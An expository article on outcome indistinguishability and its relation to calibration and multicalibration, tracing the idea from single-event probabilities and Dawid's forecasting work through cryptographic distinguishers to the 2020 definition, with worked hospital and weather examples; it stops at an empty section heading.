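# Outcome indistinguishability and its equivalence with multicalibration

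## Probabilities for single events and the idea of indistinguishability

Outcome indistinguishability is a standard for judging predicted probabilities. A predictor meets the standard if no algorithm in a chosen class can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones drawn at random from its probabilities. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Outcome Indistinguishability* by adapting a definition from cryptography. They also proved that one version of it is equivalent to multicalibration, a condition from research on algorithmic fairness under which predicted probabilities match observed frequencies within many overlapping groups. They started from an old puzzle about what the probability of a single event means.

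### The probability of an event that happens once

Suppose a hospital's software gives a patient a 30% chance of dying within five years. We can test whether a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but we can observe the patient's next five years only once. The patient will either die or survive in that time, and a 30% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) collects examples of the public use of probabilities for single events. Software that assesses people for civil commitment hearings might put one person's likelihood of a violent act in the coming months at between 20 and 32 percent, with a best estimate of 26. Angelina Jolie, explaining her preventive surgery in 2013, wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid thinks the figure came from a genetics company's website, which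 gave "up to 87%" as the risk by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. If so, it described a group and not Jolie in particular. Even a familiar forecast like a 30% chance of rain can be unclear. When researchers asked pedestrians in five cities what it meant, some thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 clouds in 100 were black.

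Meteorologists take the forecast to mean that rain follows three times in ten when the weather is like today's. We can read the patient's probability the same way, by finding similar people and counting how many of them died. But it is hard to say who counts as similar. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) repeats John Venn's example of the probability that a man called John Smith, aged 50, will die at 61. Smith belongs to many classes of people, each with its own death rate. Philosophers call this ambiguity the reference class problem, and *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 description of it. *Analysis of classical and quantum mechanical concepts of probability* (2024) quotes Richard von Mises, who built a theory of probability on frequencies, as saying that the phrase "probability of death" "has no meaning at all for us" when applied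 to a single person.

Grouping people by everything on record about them gives usable probabilities when the records are coarse. Three yes-or-no features sort 10,000 patients into eight types, with 1,250 patients in each on average, and the death rate within a type is easy to calculate. Thirty such features allow more than a billion combinations, and unless the features are strongly correlated, most of the patients will match no one else. The death rate in a group of one is either 0 or 1, which is useless as a forecast. Dwork and colleagues point out that modern prediction uses far richer records, such as a patient's genome or a borrower's browsing history. A record that identifies a person also doesn't necessarily contain the relevant facts. A genome distinguishes almost everyone except identical twins, but it does not determine whether its owner will repay a loan.

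Dropping some of the features makes the groups large enough to estimate frequencies from again, but the choice of which features to keep is arbitrary. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, consider an insurer who wants to estimate the chance that a woman called Alice will die within a year. The insurer can condition on her age and blood pressure, or add her weight, her job or her marital status. Different selections generally lead to different estimates, and it is hard to say why one should be preferred.

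Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how large such disagreements can be in medicine. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the statistical method, the definitions of the measurements, the hospital that supplied the data and the sample of patients, and applied every model to the same 100 patients. With 10,000 training cases per model, most of the models separated malignant from benign tumours well. For a single patient, though, the middle 95% of the estimates spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When only the training sample varied, the span was 0.04. More data therefore greatly reduces the disagreement due to sampling but barely affects the rest. Some of the remaining spread reflects real differences between hospitals, and the large training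 sets were synthetic, so 0.39 does not measure only the reference class problem. Barreñada and colleagues nonetheless state that "truly individual risks do not exist".

### Nature, predictors and simulated outcomes

Dwork and colleagues leave open what an individual probability is. They posit an unknown process, which they call Nature, and ask what observers could ever learn about it.

An individual, written $i$, is one case as its recorded features represent it, for example a string of $d$ bits. The set of all possible individuals is $\mathcal{X}$. Each individual has a binary outcome, 0 or 1; for the patient, let 1 mean death within five years. Nature is a joint distribution $\mathcal{D}^*$ over pairs $(i, o^*_i)$ of an individual and a real outcome, and $\mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{X}}$ is the distribution of the individuals alone. Nature's predictor $p^*$ gives each individual the true conditional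 probability

$$p^*_i = \Pr[\,o^*_i = 1 \mid i\,].$$

Data consist of individuals and outcomes. They never include a value of $p^*$.

This definition allows Nature to be deterministic, since every $p^*_i$ may be 0 or 1, in which case the individual's record already fixes the outcome. Roth and colleagues use a toy model of the weather to show why we cannot learn from observation whether Nature is random. In one world, the chance of rain is 1/2 on every date. In the other, God chose a random set of dates before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those dates and stay dry on all others. Each date comes only once, and every possible record of wet and dry days has the same probability in both worlds, so we cannot distinguish them with any amount of rainfall data.

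Data can still refute a model, even though they cannot prove one true. A forecast of 1/2 every day has a squared error (the average of the squared difference between outcome and forecast) of exactly 0.25. Roth and colleagues argue that if a rival forecaster consistently achieved 0.20 on new days, anyone who believed the constant forecast would have to admit that it was wrong.

A predictor $\tilde{p}$ is any function that gives each individual a number $\tilde{p}_i$ between 0 and 1. Take the patient with $\tilde{p}_i = 0.30$. A computer can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and record a death if the number falls below 0.30 and survival otherwise. The result is a simulated outcome, $\tilde{o}_i$. Repeating the step for every patient turns a table of predictions into an invented medical history:

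| Patient | Prediction | Random number | Simulated outcome | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |

The predictions give a probability to each of the 16 possible columns of outcomes. The simulated column has probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.252, and the real one has probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.028. A predictor is in this sense a generative model, since it can be used to produce data meant to resemble Nature's. Formally, $\mathcal{D}(\tilde{p})$ is the distribution of pairs $(i, \tilde{o}_i)$ in which the individual $i$ is drawn from $\mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{X}}$, as in Nature, and the outcome is 1 with probability $\tilde{p}_i$. This distribution can differ from Nature's only in the outcomes, and the two are identical if $\tilde{p}$ equals $p^*$.

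### Calibration

The oldest requirement on such predictions is calibration, which means that among the cases given probability $v$, a fraction $v$ should have outcome 1. In symbols, $\Pr[\,o^*_i = 1 \mid \tilde{p}_i = v\,] = v$ for every value $v$ that the predictor uses. Suppose that a predictor scores 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals, and that its scores have the same distribution in both.

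| Prediction | Patients per hospital | Deaths expected from the predictions | Deaths in hospital A | Deaths in hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 120 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 260 | 260 |

The predictor is calibrated in hospital A. In hospital B it predicts the total number of deaths correctly, but 16% of the patients with a prediction of 0.10 died, and only 45% of those with a prediction of 0.60 did. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed death rates over the patients: 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.06.

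Calibration gives the 30% a checkable meaning by using everyone else who received 30% as the patient's reference class. This class depends on the predictor. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that one calibrated forecaster may put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and another at 30% without contradiction, because they average over different sets of days. Calibration is also easy to achieve. A predictor that gives all 1,000 patients the overall rate of 0.26 is perfectly calibrated in both hospitals but useless for deciding whom to treat.

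Gopalan and Hu restate calibration in a form that leads directly to the 2020 definition. The predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the real pairs $(\tilde{p}_i, o^*_i)$ and the simulated pairs $(\tilde{p}_i, \tilde{o}_i)$ have the same distribution, so that an observer who sees only predictions and outcomes, without the patients' records, cannot tell them apart. The individuals are the same in both cases, so each prediction $v$ appears equally often, and the distributions can differ only in the share of 1s among the outcomes paired with $v$. In the simulation that share is $v$ by construction, so the distributions are the same if and only if the real share is also $v$ for every $v$.

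In hospital B, the observer can tell the difference between simulated and real cases using an algorithm that outputs 1 when the prediction is 0.60 and the patient died, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability 0.12 on a random simulated case and 0.09 on a random real case. An algorithm used in this way is called a distinguisher, and the gap of 0.03 is its advantage.

### Indistinguishability for algorithms with limited resources

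Cryptographers had long worked with distinguishers, and their main insight was to limit what a distinguisher may compute. The limit is usually on the size of a Boolean circuit, meaning the number of gates in a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes in a string of bits and outputs a single bit. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 for smokers over 65 who died needs two AND gates, if each of the three facts is one bit of the input. An ordinary program that runs for $T$ steps translates into a circuit not much larger than $T$, so size is a reasonable stand-in for running time.

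Most functions require far more computation than any such limit allows. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every function of $n$ bits needs a circuit with roughly $2^n/n$ gates, or about 36 million gates for records of only 30 bits. Nature's predictor could well be one of these functions.

Barak (2005), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes for a cryptography course, gives the definition in its concrete form. Two distributions $X$ and $Y$ are $(T, \varepsilon)$-computationally indistinguishable if

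$$\bigl|\Pr[C(X) = 1] - \Pr[C(Y) = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

for every circuit $C$ of size at most $T$. If the circuits could be of any size, the largest possible gap would be the statistical distance between $X$ and $Y$, the ordinary measure of how much two distributions differ. The limit $T$ makes room for distributions that differ enormously although nobody with a realistic budget can notice.

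A pseudorandom generator is the standard example. It is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, say of 100 bits, into a longer one, say of 200. It can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings, so its output is far from uniformly random, and a distinguisher that checked a string against the outputs from all $2^{100}$ starting points could tell the two apart almost every time. Small circuits cannot carry out that search. If they have no better method, the output can replace true coin tosses in any efficient computation. Efficient generators of this kind are conjectured to exist. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, explains that they exist if and only if one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert.

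Goldreich draws from the definition the philosophical view that randomness is relative to the observer's information and computing power. He illustrates it with a game in which Alice tosses a fair coin and Bob guesses the result. If Bob guesses before the toss, he wins half the time. He still wins half the time if he guesses while the coin is in the air, even though its motion has in principle already fixed the result. Instruments that record the motion precisely do not help if he cannot process the readings before the coin lands. If the instruments were connected to a fast enough computer, he might win far more often.

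Dwork and colleagues apply the same reasoning to predictions. Suppose that $p^*_i$ is 1 for half of all individuals and 0 for the rest, and that no efficient algorithm can guess from a record which half an individual belongs to noticeably better than a coin toss could. A predictor that gives everybody 1/2 is then wrong by 1/2 about every individual, yet no efficient observer would notice if Nature replaced $p^*$ with fair coin tosses. This reverses the roles in pseudorandomness, where a simple deterministic program stands in for true randomness, because here simple random draws stand in for a deterministic Nature that may be very complicated. The definition does not settle whether the constant 1/2 is a good prediction or an undetectable mistake.

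### Batch and online data

All of this assumes the batch setting, in which the data are independent samples from one fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}^*$. The hospital's past and future patients both come from this distribution, so a frequency measured in a large enough sample carries over to future patients. A calibrated predictor is then trivial to find, because it can predict the sample's average outcome for everyone.

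Weather forecasters usually work in the online setting, where cases arrive one at a time and each forecast must be made before the outcome is known. The theory does not assume that outcomes come from a fixed distribution, and it even allows an adversary to choose them. If the forecaster does not randomise, an adversary who can work out the next forecast can ruin the forecaster's calibration by choosing rain whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and a dry day otherwise. Dwork and colleagues work in the batch setting, though they observe that a variant of their definition, in which each distinguisher receives many samples at once, is closer to daily forecasting.

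## Calibration, from whole populations to many overlapping groups, 1982 to 2020

The theory of calibration began with daily weather forecasting. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) studied a forecaster who each day announces a probability of rain for tomorrow and then learns whether it rained. Dawid judged the forecaster by long-run calibration, which he noted had often been considered "a minimal desirable property" of forecasts. Calibration requires neither repeated trials under constant conditions nor a "true" probability of rain on any given day, and experienced weather forecasters were well calibrated.

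Dawid's theorem concerns coherent forecasters, whose forecasts all follow, by the rules of probability, from one distribution over everything that might happen. Each evening, an inspector decides whether to include the next day in a test, using anything known by then, including the forecast. Dawid proved that if the inspector selects infinitely many days, a coherent forecaster is certain that the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero. Under the forecaster's distribution, the difference between outcome and forecast has mean zero each day, given everything known beforehand. The inspector therefore cannot create a bias by choosing days, just as a gambler cannot expect to profit from a fair game by choosing when to bet. The inspector must choose before seeing the outcome, because selecting only dry days afterwards would give a rain frequency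 of zero whatever the forecasts were.

Coherent forecasters therefore cannot learn from their own failures. If it rains year after year on 80% of the days when they forecast a 50% chance, they must attribute this to chance, and if they correct their forecasts based on the record, they are no longer coherent. The conflict would disappear if some coherent distribution were calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Dawid doubted that one existed, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none does. His proof makes the true probability of rain depend on the forecast and differ from it. For example, when the forecast is 30%, the true probability is 80%, so it rains on about 80% of those days.

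### Why the forecaster has to randomise

A simpler opponent, the adversary who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, needs no probabilities at all. Suppose that the forecaster uses a fixed finite set of values, such as multiples of 0.1. A standard measure of miscalibration after $t$ days is the calibration score

$$C_t = \sum_v \bigl(\rho_t(v) - v\bigr)^2\,\frac{n_t(v)}{t},$$

where $n_t(v)$ is the number of days with forecast $v$ and $\rho_t(v)$ is the share of those days on which it rained. Here $\rho_t(v)$ is 1 for every $v$ below 1/2 and 0 for every other $v$. Each gap is at least 1/2, so the score is at least 1/4 on every day, and no amount of experience or meteorology will reduce it.

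The argument relies on the inspector treating 0.49 and 0.50 as different forecasts. A forecaster who may use any number could announce $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ rainy days out of $n$. Against this opponent, the forecasts would be 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and it would rain every second day. The forecasts approach 1/2, so an inspector who pooled all those within 0.01 of 1/2 would eventually find nothing wrong. A later approach called defensive forecasting uses smooth criteria of this kind to avoid randomisation.

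Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, kept the sharp criterion and let the forecaster randomise. Each day's weather may depend on the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far, but not on the result of that day's random draw. They showed that the forecaster can then make the calibration score as small as desired, with probability as close to 1 as desired, on every sequence of outcomes. The method requires no knowledge of meteorology.

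Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof of a slightly weaker version in their survey *Calibration*. They treat $t$ days of forecasting as a game in which the forecaster tries to minimise the calibration score and Nature tries to maximise it. The forecaster may use only the values 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, so each side has finitely many plans. For three days and forecasts in tenths, Nature has 8 possible sequences and the forecaster has $11^7$ plans, about 19 million, because a plan fixes a forecast for each of the 7 possible histories.

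Suppose that Nature had to reveal first how it would randomise among its sequences. Each day the forecaster could calculate the probability of rain given the weather so far and announce it rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over enough days, the observed frequencies would match these forecasts, and the expected score would be at most 1/k. This requires many more than $k^3$ days, which for forecasts in tenths means well over a thousand. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference in a finite game like this which side reveals its randomised plan first. The forecaster therefore has one randomised plan that keeps the expected score at or below 1/k against every sequence. This argument shows only that such a plan exists, while the 1998 paper gives an algorithm.

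Calibration improves slowly under such methods. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that after $T$ days randomised strategies reach an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ above a fixed tolerance, and prove that no strategy can beat this rate in general. Halving this excess error therefore takes four times as many days.

Calibration is weak evidence of skill. If dry and rainy days alternate forever, a forecaster who always announces 0.5 is calibrated, and so is one who announces 0 before each dry day and 1 before each rainy day. A forecaster who announces 0.1 before each dry day and 0.9 before each rainy day is not calibrated, because it never rains after 0.1 and always rains after 0.9. Yet these forecasts are far more useful than a constant 0.5.

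### Calibration on many sets of days

One remedy is to check calibration separately on many sets of days, as Dawid's inspector does. Suppose two dry days always alternate with two rainy ones, and the forecast is always a 0.5 chance of rain. It rains on half of all days, half of the odd-numbered days and half of the even-numbered days, so the forecaster passes all three checks. The forecaster fails a check on the days that follow two dry days in a row, because it rains on all of them.

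A checking rule uses the past to decide whether to select the next day. Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, proved that a forecaster can satisfy an infinite list of such rules at once. They sort the days each rule selects into bins by forecast, and their method makes the average forecast in every bin match the frequency of rain in the long run, for every sequence of weather. The list can include every rule that a computer program can carry out. Dwork and colleagues call this the "moral equivalent" of multicalibration for infinite sequences of forecasts, with sets of days in place of groups of people.

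Foster and Vohra explain that under this guarantee the forecaster's record will, at some distant time, agree with what has happened, but the next forecasts need not agree with what is about to happen. Forecasts that satisfied all conceivable checking rules, not just a countable list, would also agree with what is about to happen, but no ignorant forecaster can achieve this on every sequence.

### Every test that a true forecaster passes

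*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration. The result covers any test that reads a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes and then answers pass or fail. A true forecaster announces Nature's actual probability of rain each day, given the past. If every true forecaster passes the test with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever Nature is like, then there is a randomised method that uses no knowledge of Nature and passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every sequence of outcomes.

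The proof again reverses the order of play. If Nature revealed its randomised plan first, the forecaster could announce the probabilities that follow from it and pass, because the test is assumed to pass a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. Ky Fan's version of the minimax theorem, which covers games with infinitely many plans, then gives the forecaster a single method that works against every sequence. Nature gains nothing by randomising among several probability distributions, because the mixture is itself a distribution the forecaster could announce.

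Suppose the test covers a single day, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, and the forecast is 0.5. If the test failed this forecast whenever it rained, it would fail a true forecaster half the time, which is more than $\varepsilon$. The same holds if it failed the forecast whenever the day was dry. The test must therefore pass a forecast of 0.5 whether or not it rains, so an ignorant forecaster can always pass by saying 0.5.

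Sandroni's theorem applies only to tests that have a passing answer, which distinguishers lack. The theorem is hard to avoid for tests that do have one. Keeping the test secret does not help, since the forecaster can treat an unknown test as a random mixture of known ones. In 2008 Shmaya extended the result to every Borel test of predictions against outcomes, a class that includes practically any test one could write down, even one that takes forever to decide. Foster and Vohra describe some ways to avoid this problem. One is to inspect the forecasting method itself, including the forecasts it would have made had the weather been different. Some tests of this kind catch every ignorant forecaster, but they can take an extremely long time. Another is to use two forecasters and check whether each is calibrated on the days when the other made a particular forecast. An ignorant forecaster who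 does not know the rival's method cannot be sure of passing.

Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra found another limit in 2009, which Foster and Vohra also describe. The minimax theorem does not bound how much computation the ignorant forecaster needs. Fortnow and Vohra's test reads the record of wet and dry days as a string of bits that may encode a large number followed by its factors. Checking the factors is easy. If they are correct, the test fails any forecaster who did not give this string a high probability. True forecasters rarely fail, because a string to which Nature gives a low probability seldom occurs. But if Nature picks one large number and then writes out its factors, an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring the number. If factoring is hard, no efficient forecaster can pass the test on every sequence, although the test runs in time proportional to the length of the record.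 Foster and Vohra conclude that we should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

### From sets of days to groups of people

In the batch setting, predicting the average outcome for everyone is calibrated but can hide differences between groups. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 patients without diabetes, of whom 200 will die within five years, and 1,000 with diabetes, of whom 400 will die. Predicting a risk of 0.3 for everybody gives 600 expected deaths, which is correct, so the predictor is calibrated overall. But it is wrong by 0.1 in each group, since the true rates are 0.2 and 0.4. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 0.35, they will treat nobody, when they should have treated every patient with diabetes.

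Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, approached the problem as one of discrimination. Their example is a lender whose records show a low average repayment rate in a disadvantaged community. The lender might study other applicants carefully but give everyone in the community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability equals the community's true average, the predictions are calibrated there, yet the lender turns away every qualified member of the community. Checking calibration for a few large groups, such as those defined by race or gender, does not protect these applicants.

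We also cannot demand calibration within every possible group, because that would require perfect predictions. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find a group that did better than predicted, such as everyone who happened to repay. Either the learning algorithm overlooked these people's potential or they were lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues distinguish the two cases by asking whether the group could have been identified efficiently from the data beforehand. They consider only groups that some limited class of computations can identify, such as groups defined by the values of four features. With 30 yes-or-no features there are 438,480 such groups, and every person belongs to 27,405 of them.

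### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a collection of groups $S \subseteq \mathcal{X}$, which may overlap, and let $\alpha$ be a tolerance such as 0.05. A predictor $\tilde p$ satisfies $(\mathcal{C},\alpha)$-multiaccuracy if, for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^*_i \mid i \in S\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\tilde p_i \mid i \in S\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues called this condition accuracy in expectation, and the name multiaccuracy came later. Although $p^*$ is unobservable, its average over a group can be estimated from data, because it equals the probability that a random member has outcome 1. The constant prediction of 0.3 fails this condition when $\mathcal{C}$ includes the group of patients with diabetes and $\alpha$ is below 0.1.

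A multiaccurate predictor can still be badly calibrated. Suppose $p^*_i$ is 1/2 for everyone, and $\tilde p$ predicts 1 for a randomly chosen half of the population and 0 for the other half. The average prediction is close to 1/2 in every large group fixed in advance, so $\tilde p$ is multiaccurate, but only about half of the people with a prediction of 1 have outcome 1.

Multicalibration excludes this by comparing predictions and outcomes within each slice of a group, meaning the members who receive the same prediction. Dwork and colleagues state the definition as follows. Let $m_S$ be the number of different values that the predictor uses in $S$. The predictor satisfies $(\mathcal{C},\alpha)$-multicalibration if

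$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^*_i \mid \tilde p_i = v,\ i \in S\,] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every value $v$ whose slice contains at least a fraction $\alpha/m_S$ of the group.

The condition ignores smaller slices because no one can learn to predict them well from a reasonable amount of data. A slice that contains one patient in 10,000 will have only about ten members in a sample of 100,000. The ignored slices together make up less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the group, since there are at most $m_S$ of them and each contains less than $\alpha/m_S$ of the group. For a group of 1,000 patients, ten predicted values and a tolerance of 0.1, the condition ignores slices with fewer than 10 patients, and fewer than 100 patients in total. A predictor with 100 different values must be accurate on much smaller slices. The original 2017 definition has the same effect,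 because it exempts up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group. It also implies multiaccuracy with tolerance $2\alpha$, since the average error is at most $\alpha$ on the rest of the group and the exempt part can add at most another $\alpha$.

Nature's predictor satisfies both conditions with $\alpha = 0$ for every collection of groups. How much they require of any other predictor depends on the collection. Suppose that a hospital has four equally large types of patient with these true death rates:

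| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Treatment Y | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All patients | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only the two age groups and the two treatment groups, a prediction of 0.3 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated. It is wrong by 0.2 for every type of patient, but the errors cancel within each group. The constant forecast of 0.5 passed the checks on odd and even days for the same reason. Adding the four combinations of age and treatment to $\mathcal{C}$ forces the predictor to distinguish them.

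Other fairness criteria can conflict with accurate prediction. One of them, called balance, requires, for example, that people with outcome 0 receive the same average prediction in each group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts rain with probability 0.8 on each of ten days in one city and 0.2 in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were accurate, but they violate balance because the dry days had a forecast of 0.8 in one city and 0.2 in the other. Nature's predictor will usually violate it too. Multicalibration has a different weakness, which is that it does not correct for deficiencies in the data. If a lender's records contain only each applicant's community, calibration within every identifiable group does not help the qualified applicants. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also accept that past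 discrimination may justify preferential treatment, which multicalibration does not provide.

### Why the error is relative to the slice

The tolerance $\alpha$ in multicalibration applies to the average error within a slice, however small the slice is. An alternative is to multiply the average error by the slice's share of the population and require the product to be at most $\alpha$. This absolute version is easier to work with, but Dwork and colleagues point out that a predictor can satisfy it with random numbers.

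Suppose everyone's true probability is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. A useless predictor assigns each person, at random, one of the 20 values 0.025, 0.075, and so on up to 0.975, so each value goes to about 5% of the population. The people with a prediction of 0.975 have an average error of 0.675, the largest of any slice. The absolute measure multiplies this error by the slice's share of the population, 0.05, and gets 0.034, which is within the tolerance. The product is even smaller within a smaller group, so the predictor passes for every group. Under the relative measure the same slice fails, since 0.675 is far more than 0.05.

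The absolute measure fails here because it is applied to one slice at a time. The expected calibration error, which sums the products over all the slices, is 0.29 for this predictor and would reveal the problem. The relative condition is stricter because it applies the same standard to every slice that is not excluded. A person who receives a prediction of 0.975 then knows that, within the tolerance, 97.5% of the others with this prediction had outcome 1, both overall and within each large enough group to which the person belongs.

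### The simulation theorem of 2009

Multiaccuracy had a forerunner in complexity theory. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan studied when a simple function can stand in for a complicated one. Let $g$ be any function from $\mathcal{X}$ to the interval from 0 to 1, however hard to compute, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of functions with values in the same interval. Their theorem states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a function $h$ such that

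$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,f(i)\,(g(i) - h(i))\,]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F},$$

and that a program can compute $h$ by combining on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ functions from $\mathcal{F}$. This number does not depend on $g$. In the theorem's terms $h$ simulates $g$, because no function in the class can detect the difference between them.

To get multiaccuracy, let $g$ be Nature's predictor $p^*$, and let $\mathcal{F}$ contain, for each group $S$, the function that equals 1 on members of $S$ and 0 on everyone else. The inequality then limits the absolute error on each group, and dividing by the group's share of the population gives the relative error. To keep the relative error within 0.05 on every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, we need $\varepsilon = 0.005$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan with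 the algorithm that finds multiaccurate predictors.

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan used the theorem to imitate probability distributions. Suppose a set contains one in eight of all $n$-bit strings, and deciding whether a string belongs to it may be extremely hard. Let $g$ be 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere, and let $h$ be its simple stand-in. A program can draw strings uniformly at random and keep each string $x$ with probability $h(x)$, which takes about eight draws on average to produce one string. Small circuits cannot distinguish the result from the uniform distribution on the set. This works only for distributions spread over a large share of all strings, because the error grows as the set shrinks, just as the error in multiaccuracy grows for small groups.

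The functions in $\mathcal{F}$ depend only on the individual, not on the value of $h$, so the theorem gives multiaccuracy but not multicalibration. The slices in multicalibration also depend on the predictions. To handle them, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had to round the predictions to a grid and ensure that a learner could safely reuse one sample while the slices kept changing.

Multicalibration has since strengthened results in the field that the simulation theorem came from. A central one is the hardcore lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995. In its sharpest form, it states that if every circuit in a class gets a function wrong on at least 10% of inputs, then there is a set of about 20% of the inputs on which no circuit in the class does noticeably better than guessing. Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, measure a function's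 difficulty by the amount of noise needed to make its values look like coin tosses to the circuits. In this example, replacing the values on the other 80% of inputs with random bits is enough. This changes 40% of all values on average, whereas an easy function needs noise that changes about half. The best way of adding noise generally depends on how one measures the circuits' errors. Gopalan and colleagues use multicalibration to construct a single way of adding noise that is nearly the best for many of these measures at once.

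## Outcome indistinguishability as defined in 2020

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration compare average predictions with average outcomes inside groups of people. The definition that Dwork and her coauthors gave in 2020 allows any comparison of real and simulated outcomes that an algorithm can carry out. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a class of distinguishers, for instance all circuits with at most a million gates, and let $\varepsilon$ be a tolerance. A predictor $\tilde p$ satisfies $(\mathcal{A},\varepsilon)$-outcome indistinguishability, or OI, if every distinguisher in the class answers 1 almost equally often on real and on simulated cases. In symbols, for every $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$,

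$$\Bigl|\Pr_{(i,o^*_i)\sim\mathcal{D}^*}[A(i,o^*_i;\tilde p)=1]-\Pr_{(i,\tilde o_i)\sim\mathcal{D}(\tilde p)}[A(i,\tilde o_i;\tilde p)=1]\Bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

The $\tilde p$ after the semicolon stands for whatever access the distinguisher has to the predictor. Nature's predictor $p^*$ satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ for every class of distinguishers.

In the hospital with four equally large types of patient, the constant prediction of 0.3 was wrong by 0.2 for every type. Among patients under 65 who received treatment X, the true death rate was 0.1. A distinguisher that outputs 1 only when a patient of this type died will output 1 with probability 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 on simulated cases and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 on real ones, so its advantage is 0.05. A distinguisher that uses only age and death has no advantage, because the errors cancel within each age group. Whether the constant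 prediction passes therefore depends on which of these distinguishers the class contains.

*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) also allows distinguishers to toss coins. Coin tosses add little when the class contains all circuits of a given size, since some fixed sequence of tosses does at least as well as the average over all sequences.

### Predicting 1/2 when Nature is deterministic

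In Dwork and colleagues' example, half the population has probability 1, the other half has probability 0, and no efficient algorithm can tell the halves apart. We can now prove that predicting 1/2 for everyone passes in this example.

Any distinguisher $A$ yields an algorithm that guesses which half a person belongs to. The algorithm runs $A$ on the person's record twice, once with outcome 1 and once with outcome 0. If $A$ answers 1 only for outcome 1, the algorithm guesses that the person's probability is 1. If $A$ answers 1 only for outcome 0, the algorithm guesses 0. If $A$ gives the same answer both times, the algorithm tosses a coin.

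People for whom $A$ gives the same answer twice contribute nothing to the gap between real and simulated cases, and the guess about them is right half the time. Now take a person for whom $A$ answers 1 only for outcome 1. On simulated cases it answers 1 with probability 1/2, and on real cases it does so with probability $p^*_i$. This is also the probability that the guess is right, because $p^*_i$ is 1 or 0. The remaining people work the same way with the outcomes swapped. Averaging over everybody gives

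$$\Pr[\text{the guess is right}]=\tfrac12+\Pr[A(i,o^*_i)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i)=1].$$

A distinguisher with an advantage of 0.03 therefore gives an algorithm that guesses correctly 53% of the time, after reversing its guesses if necessary, and uses about twice the computation. So if no algorithm using twice the computation allowed to the distinguishers is correct more than 51% of the time, predicting 1/2 for everyone satisfies OI with $\varepsilon=0.01$.

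The same predictor would fail badly if a single bit of the record showed which half a person belonged to. A distinguisher could answer 1 whenever the outcome matched that bit, so it would answer 1 on every real case and on half of the simulated ones.

### The four levels of access

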